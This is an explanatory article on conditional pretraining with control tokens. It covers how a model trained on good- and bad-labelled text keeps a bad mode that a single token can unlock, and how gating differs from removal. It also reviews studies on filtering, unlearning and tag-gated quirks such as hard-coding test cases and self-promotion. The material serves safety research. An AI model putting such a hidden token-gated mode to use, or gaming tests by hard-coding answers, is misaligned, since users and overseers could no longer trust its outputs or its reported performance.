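# Undesirable behaviour retained under other control tokens after conditional training

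## How conditional training with control tokens works

Conditional training teaches a language model from text labelled with control tokens. A control token is a special vocabulary item that the developer places before each stretch of training text to mark a property of that text, such as its quality or harmfulness. The model trains on both good and bad text, but when it is used, the developer supplies only the token for good text. Developers hope the model will have learned from the bad text without writing any. However, the model also learns to write bad text after the other token, and nothing in the procedure removes that ability. How much this matters depends on the details of the training.

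### Next-token training

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For a text x made of tokens x₁ to x_T, the probability of the whole is the product of these steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise log p(x) across a large body of text. Pretraining is the first and longest round of training, and uses mostly text from the internet. To generate text, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

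A language model trained to imitate its training data is trained to predict the insults in it just as it is trained to predict the recipes. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, concludes that pure imitation conflicts with human preferences wherever the training text is not what people want from the model.

An ordinary model does not produce insults and recipes at random, of course. It goes by context, and in effect estimates from the preceding words what kind of text it is in the middle of. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this as a sum over the possible kinds f:

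p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

Their example is a corpus that mixes Wikipedia with Reddit. A few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt raise the model's estimate of the probability that the text comes from Reddit, and the model starts to write like a Reddit user. So whoever writes the context controls the estimate. If the developer supplies f as an input instead, the formula no longer includes the estimate, at least in theory.

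### Adding the control tokens

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to undesirable text, and later work on the subject builds on that version.

1. Cut every document into segments, which are sentences for prose and lines for code.
2. Run an automatic scorer over each segment. A higher score R means a more acceptable segment.
3. Compare R with a threshold t.
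4. Put the good token before the segment if R is at least t, and the bad token if it is not.
5. Train on the result with the ordinary next-token loss.
6. At use, start the text with the good token and let the model continue.

If xⁱ is the i-th segment of a document, cⁱ its control token and π the model, training maximises

L(x) = log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

which splits, by the same product rule as before, into

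L(x) = Σᵢ [ log π(cⁱ | everything earlier) + log π(xⁱ | everything earlier, cⁱ) ]

The right-hand term teaches the model to write a segment given its label. Good and bad segments enter it with the same sign and weight, so training also rewards the model for predicting a bad segment well, provided that the bad token precedes it. This training gives the model two modes, where a mode is the distribution of text that the model produces under one control token.

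The left-hand term trains the model to predict the label of the next segment. As a result, the model can generate a bad token in the middle of a text and continue from there. Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting the bad token's probability to zero at every step. For prose, they also blocked the good token after it had opened the text. For code, they let the model generate a good token before each new line and removed these tokens afterwards.

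They also left a random 1% of sentences without any token. This slightly improved the model's general ability, with a negligible increase in bad output. They guess that without these sentences, untagged text would be unlike anything in the model's training data.

A perfect learner starting a fresh text after the good token would produce the same kind of segment as a model trained only on the segments above the threshold, with no sign of the bad text. Unlike that model, it would also have gained whatever knowledge of language and the world the bad text carries, and the ability to produce bad text after the bad token.

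### The 2023 experiments

The models were small even for their day. Korbak and colleagues used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, with 124 million parameters, and trained it from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. There were three tasks, each with its own scorer and its own models:

- **Toxicity.** Detoxify, a classifier of abusive comments, estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic. The text came from the Pile, a large public collection.
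- **Personal information.** Scrubadub, a detector of names, email addresses, phone numbers and the like, counted what it found in each sentence, again in text from the Pile.
- **Python style.** A standard checker counted violations of PEP8, the style guide for the Python language, in each line of 1.5 million files from GitHub.

The thresholds were strict. For personal information and Python style, a segment got the bad token after a single detected violation. For toxicity, the cut-off was a probability of about 0.00056, so even a sentence with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic got the bad token. "Bad" means only that a segment was on the wrong side of the threshold, and much harmless prose was labelled this way.

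Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt and ran the scorer over them. Mean toxicity was 0.0141 under standard training and 0.0011 under the good token, roughly thirteen times lower. The score was still falling when training ended. The model using the good token was also more resistant than the standard model to prompts written to provoke bad output, though not completely resistant.

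Conditional training reduced ability little, if at all, on most measures. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which each model is trained further, the toxicity model averaged 71.4 and the personal-information model 72.5, against 72.1 for standard training. On a test of writing working programs, however, the methods that used the scores fell further behind standard training, and conditional training was no longer the best of them. Only filtering, which discards the low-scoring documents, caught up with standard training, on the measure that allows 100 attempts at each problem.

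For personal information, conditional training also worked better when used from the start, reaching a score of 0.0013. A model that switched from standard to conditional training halfway through the data reached a worse score of 0.0018, even though half the data is far more than fine-tuning (the shorter training that normally follows pretraining) usually gets.

The toxicity figure of 0.0011 has two limitations. Detoxify both assigned the labels and graded the samples, so any toxicity it fails to detect would be missed both times. More importantly here, the figure covers only samples generated with the good token, with both control tokens blocked after that first token. It doesn't measure what the model would produce under the other token.

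### The rival objectives, and why the bad text stayed in

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other ways of using the scores. Filtering removes every document whose average score is too low and repeats the rest to keep the number of training tokens the same. Unlikelihood training keeps the low-scoring segments but lowers the probability of each token in them. Reward-weighted regression keeps all the text and weights each segment by an exponential of its score, so that better text counts for more. Advantage-weighted regression does the same with the difference between the score and the model's running prediction of it.

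The two weighting methods produced only slightly less bad output than standard training and lost significant ability. Unlikelihood training worked well for toxicity but barely at all for the other two tasks. Filtering, the strongest competitor to conditional training, came first or second at reducing bad output on every task and beat conditional training on Python style, but it lost the most ability of any method on Python style and personal information. Only conditional training was on the frontier in all three tasks, meaning that no other method beat it on both bad output and general ability.

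That trade-off is the main reason for keeping the bad text. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier findings that heavy filtering damages a model's abilities, when good data is already scarce. They also cite findings that narrower data can make a model less robust and amplify social biases. They wanted the model to learn from undesirable text without imitating it.

Later evidence on filtering is mixed. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on raw web text and another on only the safest part of it, then fine-tuned both on harmless mathematics problems. The model trained on the safest text fulfilled more harmful requests, 43.8% against 38.8%. Their explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe text has not learned how to respond to it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed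 individual tokens, where Korbak and colleagues had removed whole documents. This removed the targeted knowledge with less damage to other capabilities, and it worked better as models grew. They tested it on medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and they still call filtering a blunt instrument. But the 2023 comparison used the crudest form of filtering on very small models, so it should not settle how filtering compares with conditional training today.

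### Where the idea came from

Control tokens predate their use for safety. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text in which every sequence began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. The model learned p(x | c), the probability of a text given its code, with the usual loss. Given the same opening words about a knife, it wrote a horror story under one code and a product review under another. It could also estimate which source a given text most resembled. Most codes identified a text's source without rating its quality, although a reviewer's star rating could also serve as a code. Korbak and colleagues changed what the label meant and applied it to single sentences and lines instead of long sequences, which they found worked substantially better.

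The practice of training on failures and then asking for success comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used recorded attempts at games and simulated robot control, most of them mediocre, and placed before each action the total reward the attempt collected from then on. A model trained to predict the actions could then be given a high target and would produce the actions that tended to go with it. In the paper's simplest illustration, the training data were all random walks on a graph, yet the model produced shortest paths when asked for the highest total reward. The paper also compared this method with imitating only the best part of the data, which is a form of filtering, and the two performed about equally well on most of the robot-control tasks.

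*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) combined these two lines of work. Its method samples text from an existing model, sorts it by reward into five levels, gives each level a token, fine-tunes the model on all the text, and repeats. With the top token, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic fell from 52% to 3.5%. *Quark* describes this as unlearning, but training draws equally on all five levels, so the model is still trained to produce the worst text in the pool after the bottom token.

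### What later work changed

One way to extend the method is to use finer labels. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a second model grade documents, then put either one of five quality levels or a short written critique before each document. They wanted to improve ability rather than safety. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained this way from scratch averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, against 43.1 for standard training. In a further run, labelling 15% of the data worked about as well as labelling all of it. The labels were ordinary words rather than special vocabulary items, which makes control tokens harder to distinguish from plain text.

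Coarse labels may not speed up learning. *Beyond URLs* (2025) matched the performance of 100 billion tokens of standard pretraining with only 60 billion when fine-grained labels came before the text, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. Labelled pretraining has also been used for large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model with 11 billion active parameters, was trained with a readable line before each example giving its type, language, domain and source. Like the codes in CTRL, this line describes the text but does not mark it as undesirable.

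Castillo and colleagues take this furthest, with a 3-billion-parameter model that uses 844 labels instead of two. The developer can mark each label as present or absent, or leave it open. The labels enter through a separate part of the network that the model can read from but not write to, so the text can influence it only indirectly. When no one sets the labels, the model predicts them.

Another change is to label only the harmful text. Maini and colleagues insert a warning tag at various points in harmful segments. This method has no good token, so normal use means leaving the tag out.

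Developers can also introduce the tags after the original pretraining. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) take a finished model and train it further on biology texts with a token before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune it to answer hazardous questions after that token and refuse them without it. They leave the token out of the loss, so their model, unlike the 2023 models, is never trained to produce it.

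## What it means for a bad mode to be retained

Writing the training text as a mixture shows that the loss is lowest only when the bad mode is accurate. It also shows roughly how bad that mode is, which depends heavily on where the developer sets the threshold.

### The training text as a mixture

Take the first segment of each document, so that there is no earlier text to consider. Let p(c) be the share of these segments that carry control token c, and p(x | c) the distribution of the text that follows that token. All the text together is then a mixture:

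p(x) = Σ_c p(c) · p(x | c) = p(good) · p(x | good) + p(bad) · p(x | bad)

The model π learns from samples of this mixture. Averaged over the training data, the part of the loss that concerns the text is

Σ_c p(c) · [ H(c) + KL( p(· | c) ‖ π(· | c) ) ]

H(c) is the entropy of the text under token c, the unpredictability that no model can remove. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match. The loss is therefore lowest only when the model matches the data under both tokens.

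Suppose a model gave every bad-labelled sentence half its true probability and assigned the other half to strings that nobody writes. Its average loss per sentence would be p(bad) · log 2 higher, and further training would push it back towards an accurate bad mode. The same holds for later segments, with all the probabilities conditional on the earlier text. Korbak and colleagues similarly write in a forum post about their work that the model learns from undesirable content too, "because it's required to model the entire distribution".

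A perfect learner that chose its own control token, in proportion to p(c), and then wrote the text would reproduce p(x), just as a standard model would. So conditional training doesn't change the overall distribution the model learns. It gives the developer a way to select one term of the sum. (The presence of the other term also limits how well the model can resist prompts, as a later section explains.)

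### One network with two modes

The mixture describes the model's outputs and doesn't imply that the network has separate parts for producing good and bad text. The same parameters compute both distributions, and the input differs by one token. Both modes use what the model has learned about grammar, facts and the meanings of words.

Some parts of the network may still specialise in one mode, but this has to be tested empirically because the formula can't settle it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes gradient routing, which tries to separate a model's capabilities into different parts of the network from the start of training. Conditional training has no such step, so a developer who wants to remove the bad mode has no known component to remove. Deleting the bad token before release (covered later with attacks on the weights) removes the label but leaves the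 shared parameters in place.

### Gating and removal

Gating makes a behaviour depend on a token or context while leaving the ability in the model. Removal leaves the model without the ability to produce the behaviour under any token or prompt. To apply this distinction, we need three terms that people often run together:

- A model has the **ability** to do something if there is some input after which it does it reliably.
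- Its **disposition** is how likely it is to do it after a particular input. One ability can go with many dispositions, such as a strong one after the bad token and a weak one after the good token.
- Its **default mode** is what it does when no control token is supplied.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities between models, makes a similar distinction. It counts a capability as present if average performance over a range of queries and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. It then separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. Under these definitions, gating a behaviour leaves it latent, while removing it makes it absent.

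The definition of ability must exclude cases where the prompt supplies the content being tested for, because almost any language model can repeat an insult already in its prompt.

It is much harder to prove that a behaviour has been removed than to prove that a model can still produce it, which takes only one successful prompt. Even after a thousand prompts fail, another might succeed. Researchers therefore also measure how much further training it takes to bring the behaviour back. If it returns after less training than a model that never had it would need, some trace of it remained. This test provides evidence about removal but doesn't define it, because further training produces a different model.

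Gating can also be incomplete, reducing a behaviour outside its intended context without eliminating it. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing AI systems that misbehave in a context marked by a new token and behave well elsewhere. They then fine-tuned it to give risky advice with that token in the prompt. Without the token, it still gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning without the documents or the token.

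### Four models compared

The definitions give different answers for four ways of handling undesirable text.

| Training method | Ability to produce the bad text | Default mode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered data | Weak or absent, if the filter worked | Unspecified | Removal, to a degree |
| Unlikelihood | Depends on the task | Avoids the penalised text | Unclear |
| Refusal training | Present | Refuses | Gating by the content of the request |
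| Conditional training | Present | Depends on the untagged training text | Gating by a token |

Filtering the training data is the clearest case of removal, at least for specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had removed text about hazardous biology. On questions where the model had to rate each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the relevant text. Yet they performed well when the prompt included a paper abstract containing the answer, so they lacked the knowledge but kept the general ability to read.

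Filtering doesn't determine the default mode. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) point out in *DETER* that it gives the model no explicit signal about how to behave on the missing subject. For example, one medically filtered model in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* answered a health question by saying that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model. When Rathi and Radford trained them to refuse medical questions, the version with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one. So a developer can teach a model to refuse questions on a subject even when it lacks the ability to answer them.

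Toxicity is harder to filter out than medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford note that a model trained without toxic text will still have seen the same words in harmless contexts. A filter can keep out the facts about a virus, but an insult is mostly a new arrangement of familiar words.

Unlikelihood training replaces log π(token | earlier text) with log(1 − π(token | earlier text)) for each token in a bad segment, so the objective never rewards the model for predicting bad text accurately. On toxicity, this appears to remove the bad mode. Korbak and colleagues used another model to search for prompts that would elicit toxic text from each of their models. The most effective prompts drew a mean toxicity of 0.96 from the standard model, 0.16 from the conditional model under its good token, and only about 0.008 from the unlikelihood model. But on personal information, the unlikelihood model was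 the least robust of all. The toxicity model's resistance also came with a lower GLUE average, 68.8 against 72.1 for standard training.

These attacks used only prompts, so they can't show whether the ability was gone or only well hidden. Evidence from a related method suggests that negative training can remove an ability more thoroughly than filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data and, every 50 steps, took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed documents. They compared this model with one trained with filtering alone, counting how many tokens of medical papers each needed to reach the loss of an unfiltered model. At about a billion parameters, the model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while the one with negative training needed 2.09 million, about twenty times as many.

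Even the larger figure is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. It's also far below the 300 million tokens that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood, but the two tests aren't comparable because one measured the prediction of medical text and the other measured answers to questions. Removal can be partial, and its measured extent depends on the test.

A model trained to refuse after ordinary pretraining has already learned the material. *Deep Ignorance* opens with Jain and colleagues' (2023) description of fine-tuning as usually adding a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. Whether a refusal-trained model shows those capabilities depends on how it interprets the content of the request.

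A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge can make this gating look like removal. Lee and colleagues put open-ended questions about hazardous biology to several versions of one model. The original answered 42.7% correctly. A version trained only to refuse answered 2.0% correctly and refused 94.7%. A version treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal representation of a subject, answered 8.4% correctly, refused almost nothing and got 91.2% wrong. The refusal-trained version had the lowest accuracy even though its training wasn't meant to remove the knowledge. Accuracy measured without trying to elicit the knowledge therefore can't show whether a model lacks it or is only refusing to answer.

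Conditional training deliberately teaches a model to produce bad text after the bad token, and the model gets better at this for as long as training continues. A refusal-trained model has the ability left over from pretraining. The condition for using the ability is also simpler in a conditionally trained model, since it is a single known token and requires no judgement about the request. The model's behaviour without that token depends on details that the definition leaves open, such as how much untagged text the model saw and whether the developer also trained it to refuse when the token is absent.

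### How bad the bad mode is

When a reader of the forum post asked whether anyone had tried the 2023 models in their bad mode, Korbak replied that they tended to generate toxic text. The bad mode was "not bad all the time", though, because the threshold was cautious: only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good token, and the rest got the bad one. Korbak added that the team hadn't systematically compared the capabilities of the two modes. This reply is the only direct report of what the 2023 bad mode produced, and it includes no toxicity score.

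The mixture formula can supply a rough one. Let w be the share of text under the bad token, M the mean toxicity of all the text, and g and b the means of the good and bad modes. Then M = w·b + (1 − w)·g, and so

b = [ M − (1 − w) · g ] / w

Korbak and colleagues measured 0.0141 for the standard model, which can stand in for M, and 0.0011 for the good mode. With w at 0.95, b is (0.0141 − 0.05 × 0.0011) / 0.95, or about 0.0148. Holding M and g fixed and changing only the share gives very different bad modes:

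| Share of text under the bad token | Mean toxicity of the bad mode | Compared with the good mode |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0148 | 13 times |
| 50% | 0.027 | 25 times |
| Worst 20% | 0.066 | 60 times |
| Worst 5% | 0.26 | 237 times |

With the threshold Korbak described, the bad mode would be only about 5% more toxic on average than a standard model trained on the same text. Like unfiltered internet text, its output would contain a lot of harmless prose and occasional abuse. If the bad token marked only the worst 5% of the text, the same formula would give a mode about eighteen times as toxic as the standard model.

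The calculation is idealised and rests on several assumptions:

- The model has learned both modes perfectly, and the standard model's samples have the same mean toxicity as the training text.
- The way of drawing samples doesn't matter. In fact, the published figures come from settings that favour likely words, which can shift the averages.
- Scores for sentences and for whole samples are interchangeable. The labels applied to single sentences, while the published scores are for samples of up to 128 tokens.
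- The good mode's mean stays at 0.0011 wherever the threshold is.

The last assumption is certainly wrong for the lower rows. A good token that covers 95% of the text includes many sentences that a stricter threshold would exclude, so its mean would rise and the bad mode's would fall. If g were 0.005, the bottom row would be 0.19 instead of 0.26. The top row hardly depends on g, because the good mode contributes only 5% of the text. An average also hides the extremes, so a mode with a mean of 0.0148 can still produce very abusive passages.

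### What coarse labels put in each mode

With two labels and a strict threshold, most of what the bad mode retains isn't undesirable. In the personal-information task, for example, Korbak and colleagues report that the detector also flagged the names of places and organisations. A single name was enough for the bad token, so "Paris is the capital of France" would count as bad if the detector recognised the names, as would most sentences of history or news. That model's bad mode therefore contains much of its factual writing. The good mode uses the same parameters but has been trained to avoid naming people or places.

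Errors in the other direction put bad text into the good mode. If one in a thousand good-labelled sentences is an insult that the scorer missed, a perfect learner will write insults at that rate after the good token. More training on the same labels won't correct this, because the errors are part of the distribution the model is learning. Small amounts of text can matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.

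Labelling errors don't explain all the toxicity in samples from the good mode. All the good-labelled training sentences had toxicity scores of at most 0.00056, yet the samples averaged 0.0011, about twice that. Part of the gap may come from scoring longer passages, and part from the model not having fully learned the difference between the good and bad labels.

Lee and colleagues tested how much text to mark by scoring each sentence in a collection of biology papers on how closely its wording resembled a set of hazard-related keywords, then varying the threshold for marking. Their outcome measure, which has a maximum of 1, combined the share of hazardous answers suppressed with the share of virology knowledge kept. It was 0.701 with no sentences marked in this stage and peaked at 0.831 with 40.5% marked. With only 25% marked, the model answered more hazardous questions correctly. With 86%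 marked, the token covered biology in general, and the model did worse on harmless virology.

Even at the best setting, some of the marked sentences were odd choices. In one passage about the Epstein–Barr virus, the token came before a sentence on how immune cells control the infection, while the clinical sentences on either side were unmarked. The best share rose to about 64.5% when the questions were open-ended instead of multiple-choice. In both formats, the best share roughly matched the hazard level of the fine-tuning questions, so there may be no single correct threshold for a body of text.

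More levels would sort the text better. Lu and colleagues used five reward levels, so only the lowest-scoring fifth of the samples went under the bottom token, and the milder failures went into the levels above. But a bottom mode with less ordinary text is also worse to retain, as the table's lower rows show.

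## What the model does when the token is missing

The good results of the 2023 experiments depend on having the good token at the start of the text. The token can easily be missing. A person who downloads the model may not know to add it, or software that shortens a long conversation may cut it off. Without it, the model runs in its default mode.

Without a control token, the model may write an average of all its modes. It may also respond to the prompt as unfamiliar input and produce worse text in general. Or it may have a default that the developer trained on purpose, such as clean text or a refusal. The result depends on the training data, mainly the text that the developer left untagged.

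### How untagged text sets the default

Suppose that some of the training text has no control token, and let q(k) be the share of this untagged text that is of kind k, good or bad. By the same argument as for the tagged modes, the loss is lowest when

p(x | no token) = q(good) · p(x | good) + q(bad) · p(x | bad)

This looks like the earlier mixture formula, but the weights come from the untagged text alone, so a developer can set the default mode separately from the tagged modes. If the untagged text is a random sample of all the text, the default is the average of all the text, as in a standard model. If the untagged text is all good, the default is the good mode.

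If the training data contains no untagged text, the formula doesn't apply. The loss never includes an untagged segment, so training doesn't directly constrain how the model handles one.

An experiment on artificial text fits the averaging case. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) compared models trained on text generated from formal grammars, with and without metadata (information about a text, placed in front of it). When the test text had no metadata, both kinds of model predicted the next token about equally well on average. When it had metadata, the models trained with metadata did much better.

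### Tagging everything, or only a fraction

Korbak and colleagues tagged all but 1% of sentences. They guessed that untagged text would be unfamiliar to a model trained only on tagged sentences, but they had only indirect evidence for this. One of their measures of general ability was how well a model predicted text written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. That text has no control tokens between sentences, and leaving 1% of the training sentences untagged slightly improved results on this measure.

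A model of this kind can also generate a token when none is given. With about 95% of tagged sentences under the bad token, a perfect learner given no token would start with the bad token about 94% of the time, the good token 5% of the time and plain text 1% of the time.

Software can block both control tokens, but if it also fails to supply the good one, the model can rely only on what it learned from the untagged 1% of the training text. That 1% was a random sample, so the model's default output would resemble the average of all the training text. For a perfect learner, omitting the good token would therefore undo the whole thirteenfold improvement in toxicity. This is a calculation rather than a measurement, because the published scores come only from samples that began with the good token.

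However, the prose samples give some evidence about untagged text, because both tokens were blocked after the opening one, which left every later sentence without a token. The samples were still much cleaner than the standard model's, presumably because clean sentences tend to follow clean sentences. The missing tokens may also partly explain why the samples scored about twice the threshold for good sentences.

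Google's PaLM 2, a large model from 2023, is an early case of partial tagging. According to Korbak and colleagues, it obtained good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data. *Dolma* (2024), which presents an open training corpus, reports that Google identified toxic text with an automatic scorer but gave too little detail about the scoring or the control tokens for anyone to reproduce them. If Google chose the tagged fraction at random, the model's behaviour without a token would again reflect the average of the training data, but input without a token would at least be familiar, since most of the training text had none.

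Partial tagging also requires less labelling. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), which marked training text as toxic or non-toxic, lists the need to label the whole dataset as a limitation. It also acknowledges that the model would generate toxic text if given the toxic label.

### Tagging only the harmful text

In the third design, the developer tags only harmful text, as Maini and colleagues did with their warning tag, so there is no good token. In the formula, q(bad) is then close to zero, and the default mode is the good mode.

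A model that needs a token to behave safely fails whenever someone forgets the token, which is an ordinary mistake. Forgetting the token does no harm if the model needs it to behave unsafely, but that model fails when something adds the token or has the same effect.

The disadvantage is that every harmful passage the scorer misses goes into the default mode, which everyone uses. Suppose 5% of the text is harmful and the scorer misses a tenth of it. The untagged text then consists of the harmless 95% and the missed 0.5%, so about 0.52% of it is harmful. That is roughly a tenth of the 5% that would be harmful if the untagged text were chosen at random. But text that nobody has scored would also go into the default, with all its harmful passages. With a token that marks good text, unscored text never enters the good mode, because a passage has to pass the scorer to get the token.

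A developer can also lower the scorer's threshold for harm, so that doubtful passages get the tag. This makes the default cleaner but narrower. With a cut-off as strict as the one in the 2023 toxicity task, only about 5% of sentences would remain untagged.

The formula also assumes that the model can't add the missing tag by itself, so the developer has to leave the tag out of the loss or block it during generation.

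### Metadata Conditioning

The most direct measurements of how a model trained with labels behaves without them come from work on training efficiency. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the source website's address before each document for the first 90% of training. They left the addresses out for the last 10%, which they call the cooldown. They calculated the loss only over the documents, so they never trained the model to write addresses.

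The cooldown was meant to let people use the model without metadata. To test whether the cooldown was necessary, Gao and colleagues trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on 160 billion tokens with different mixtures of text, then tested them all on ten benchmarks without addresses. The table shows the average and the two benchmarks with the largest changes, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning).

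| Training text | Average of ten | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 | 42.7 | 64.8 |
| Addresses throughout | 50.3 | 28.8 | 37.2 |
| 90% with addresses, 10% without, mixed together | 56.4 | 43.1 | 63.7 |
| 90% with addresses, then 10% without | 56.7 | 44.1 | 63.8 |

The second row shows what can happen when a model has never seen untagged text. The result supports Korbak and colleagues' guess, and the loss of ability is much larger than the slight one they had noticed. ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA account for about three-quarters of the total fall. Most of the other scores dropped by a few points, and the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 35.2 to 41.0. Because the loss is so uneven, a developer who checked only a few benchmarks could miss it.

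A small amount of untagged text was enough to prevent it. Extending the cooldown to 20% of training left the average almost unchanged at 56.8, and extending it to 30% lowered the average to 56.2. Gao and colleagues ran each configuration once, but when they repeated the last tenth of standard training on different data, the average varied by only about 0.1, so a gap of more than five points is unlikely to be due to chance.

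The cooldown gave the model a usable default without removing its other modes. With no worked examples in the prompt, the finished model scored 54.7 on CommonsenseQA without an address, 60.9 with the address of a trivia website, and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The score without an address was also between the other two on the three other benchmarks in this test. These results fit the idea that the default is an average over many sources, but two addresses are far too few to establish it.

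For toxicity, Gao and colleagues copied the 2023 procedure, sampling from each model once with only the marker that opens a document and once with Wikipedia's address. The address made the cooled-down model's toxicity "several-fold" lower. It also lowered the standard model's toxicity, but by less. This is unsurprising, because an address is ordinary text that a standard model can use to predict what comes next.

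The untagged samples were more toxic because the cooldown used the same kind of web documents as the rest of training, which taught the model to write like the web in general. A developer who wanted clean untagged output could try using only good text in the cooldown. Gao and colleagues didn't test that or study how their method interacts with the fine-tuning that normally follows pretraining.

Replacing each address with a random string gave the same benchmark average of 56.7, so the labels did not have to be meaningful. The model benefited from having documents from the same source grouped together, and any consistent marker could do that.

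### When a label is not a gate

Marking a behaviour with a token in the training text doesn't guarantee that the trained model will show it only when the token is present. If the behaviour depends only weakly on the token, or not at all, the model also shows it by default. O'Brien and colleagues' model is a partial example, since it still gave risky advice 21% of the time without its token.

Written warnings can fail more completely. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on several datasets about insecure code. One presented the insecure code as correct, and another put it inside explicit warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Two more contained no insecure code, only explanations of security flaws or passing references to them in fiction and news. Enkhbayar mixed all of these with clean code, and made a final dataset of only secure examples.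 Enkhbayar then asked each model for code that often has flaws, such as database queries and login systems, and counted how often the output was insecure.

| Fine-tuning examples | Insecure outputs |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Explanations without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references | 23.3% |
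| Secure code only | 10.0% |

Enkhbayar concludes that the warnings gave essentially no protection, since the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% isn't statistically significant. But all six rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about thirty outputs per model. With so few, even a difference of twenty points wouldn't be significant, so the data can't rule out that warnings help somewhat. The data do make it very unlikely that warnings work well, because the rate for the model trained with warnings was far above the original 16.7%.

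Only the harmful text was tagged in this case, so the model's default output should have been clean. It probably failed because the model wrote the label itself. Every output of the warning-trained model included the warning, even though the prompts didn't ask for one, and the model then usually wrote the kind of insecure code that had followed the warning in training. The model still associated the insecure code with its label, but nothing stopped it from producing both. Korbak and colleagues avoided this by blocking the bad token, which is easy with a special vocabulary item and much harder with a warning in ordinary words.

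Enkhbayar instead suggests that the warnings failed because the model's internal representation doesn't separate describing a flaw from committing it. In a second model, Gemma-2-2B, an internal feature associated with running code was strongly active when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and only weakly active when it wrote safe code. But because the model was writing insecure code in both of the first two cases, the feature would probably be active even if the warning worked perfectly as a gate, so this evidence doesn't settle why the warnings failed.

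Leaving the label out of the loss prevents the model from learning to write it, but behaviour trained under the label can still appear without it. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained four "quirks", or unusual behaviours, into Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, using synthetic documents that describe an AI behaving in the desired way. As a side effect, this kind of training makes the model start to treat unrelated fictional things as real. A common remedy is to put a tag before every document and leave the tag out of the loss, and they tested how well this works.

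The researchers stored the change to the model's weights separately, as an adapter. In the paper's proposed method, grafting, they train the adapter on the model as it was before instruction training and then add it to the finished model. They can also multiply the adapter by a strength, where 1 is the strength used in training. The table shows how strongly the grafted models expressed each quirk when answering users' questions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

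| Quirk | Original model | Trained without tags | Trained with tags | With tags, strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual optimism | 0.2 | 41.2 | 11.6 | 54.2 |
| Animal welfare | 34.0 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| Hard-coding test cases | 35.3 | 54.0 | 53.0 | 67.8 |
| Self-promotion | 29.0 | 53.1 | 47.0 | 67.2 |

Without the tag, expression of contextual optimism fell from 41.2 to 11.6, but the other three quirks fell by less than three points on average. Most of the trained behaviour therefore still appeared in the default mode, even though every document that taught it had carried a tag.

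The same tag limited the side effect much better. In models trained directly, without grafting, the average probability that made-up names referred to real things was 58.8% without tags and 27.7% with them. But the models' belief in the invented companies and people the documents described stayed at 88% or more for every quirk. So a single tag can gate one result of training fairly well and barely affect another.

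Raising the adapter's strength to 1.5 brought contextual optimism back to 54.2, higher than in the model trained without tags. The tag had reduced how much the model showed the behaviour by default, but the adapter still contained it, which is gating rather than removal in the terms used earlier. When Nutter and colleagues trained the model directly, the score rose only from 12.4 to 21.1. A higher strength also amplifies everything else in the adapter, including the side effect. They didn't run the untagged adapters at 1.5, so it's impossible to tell how much the tag was still suppressing the behaviour at that strength.

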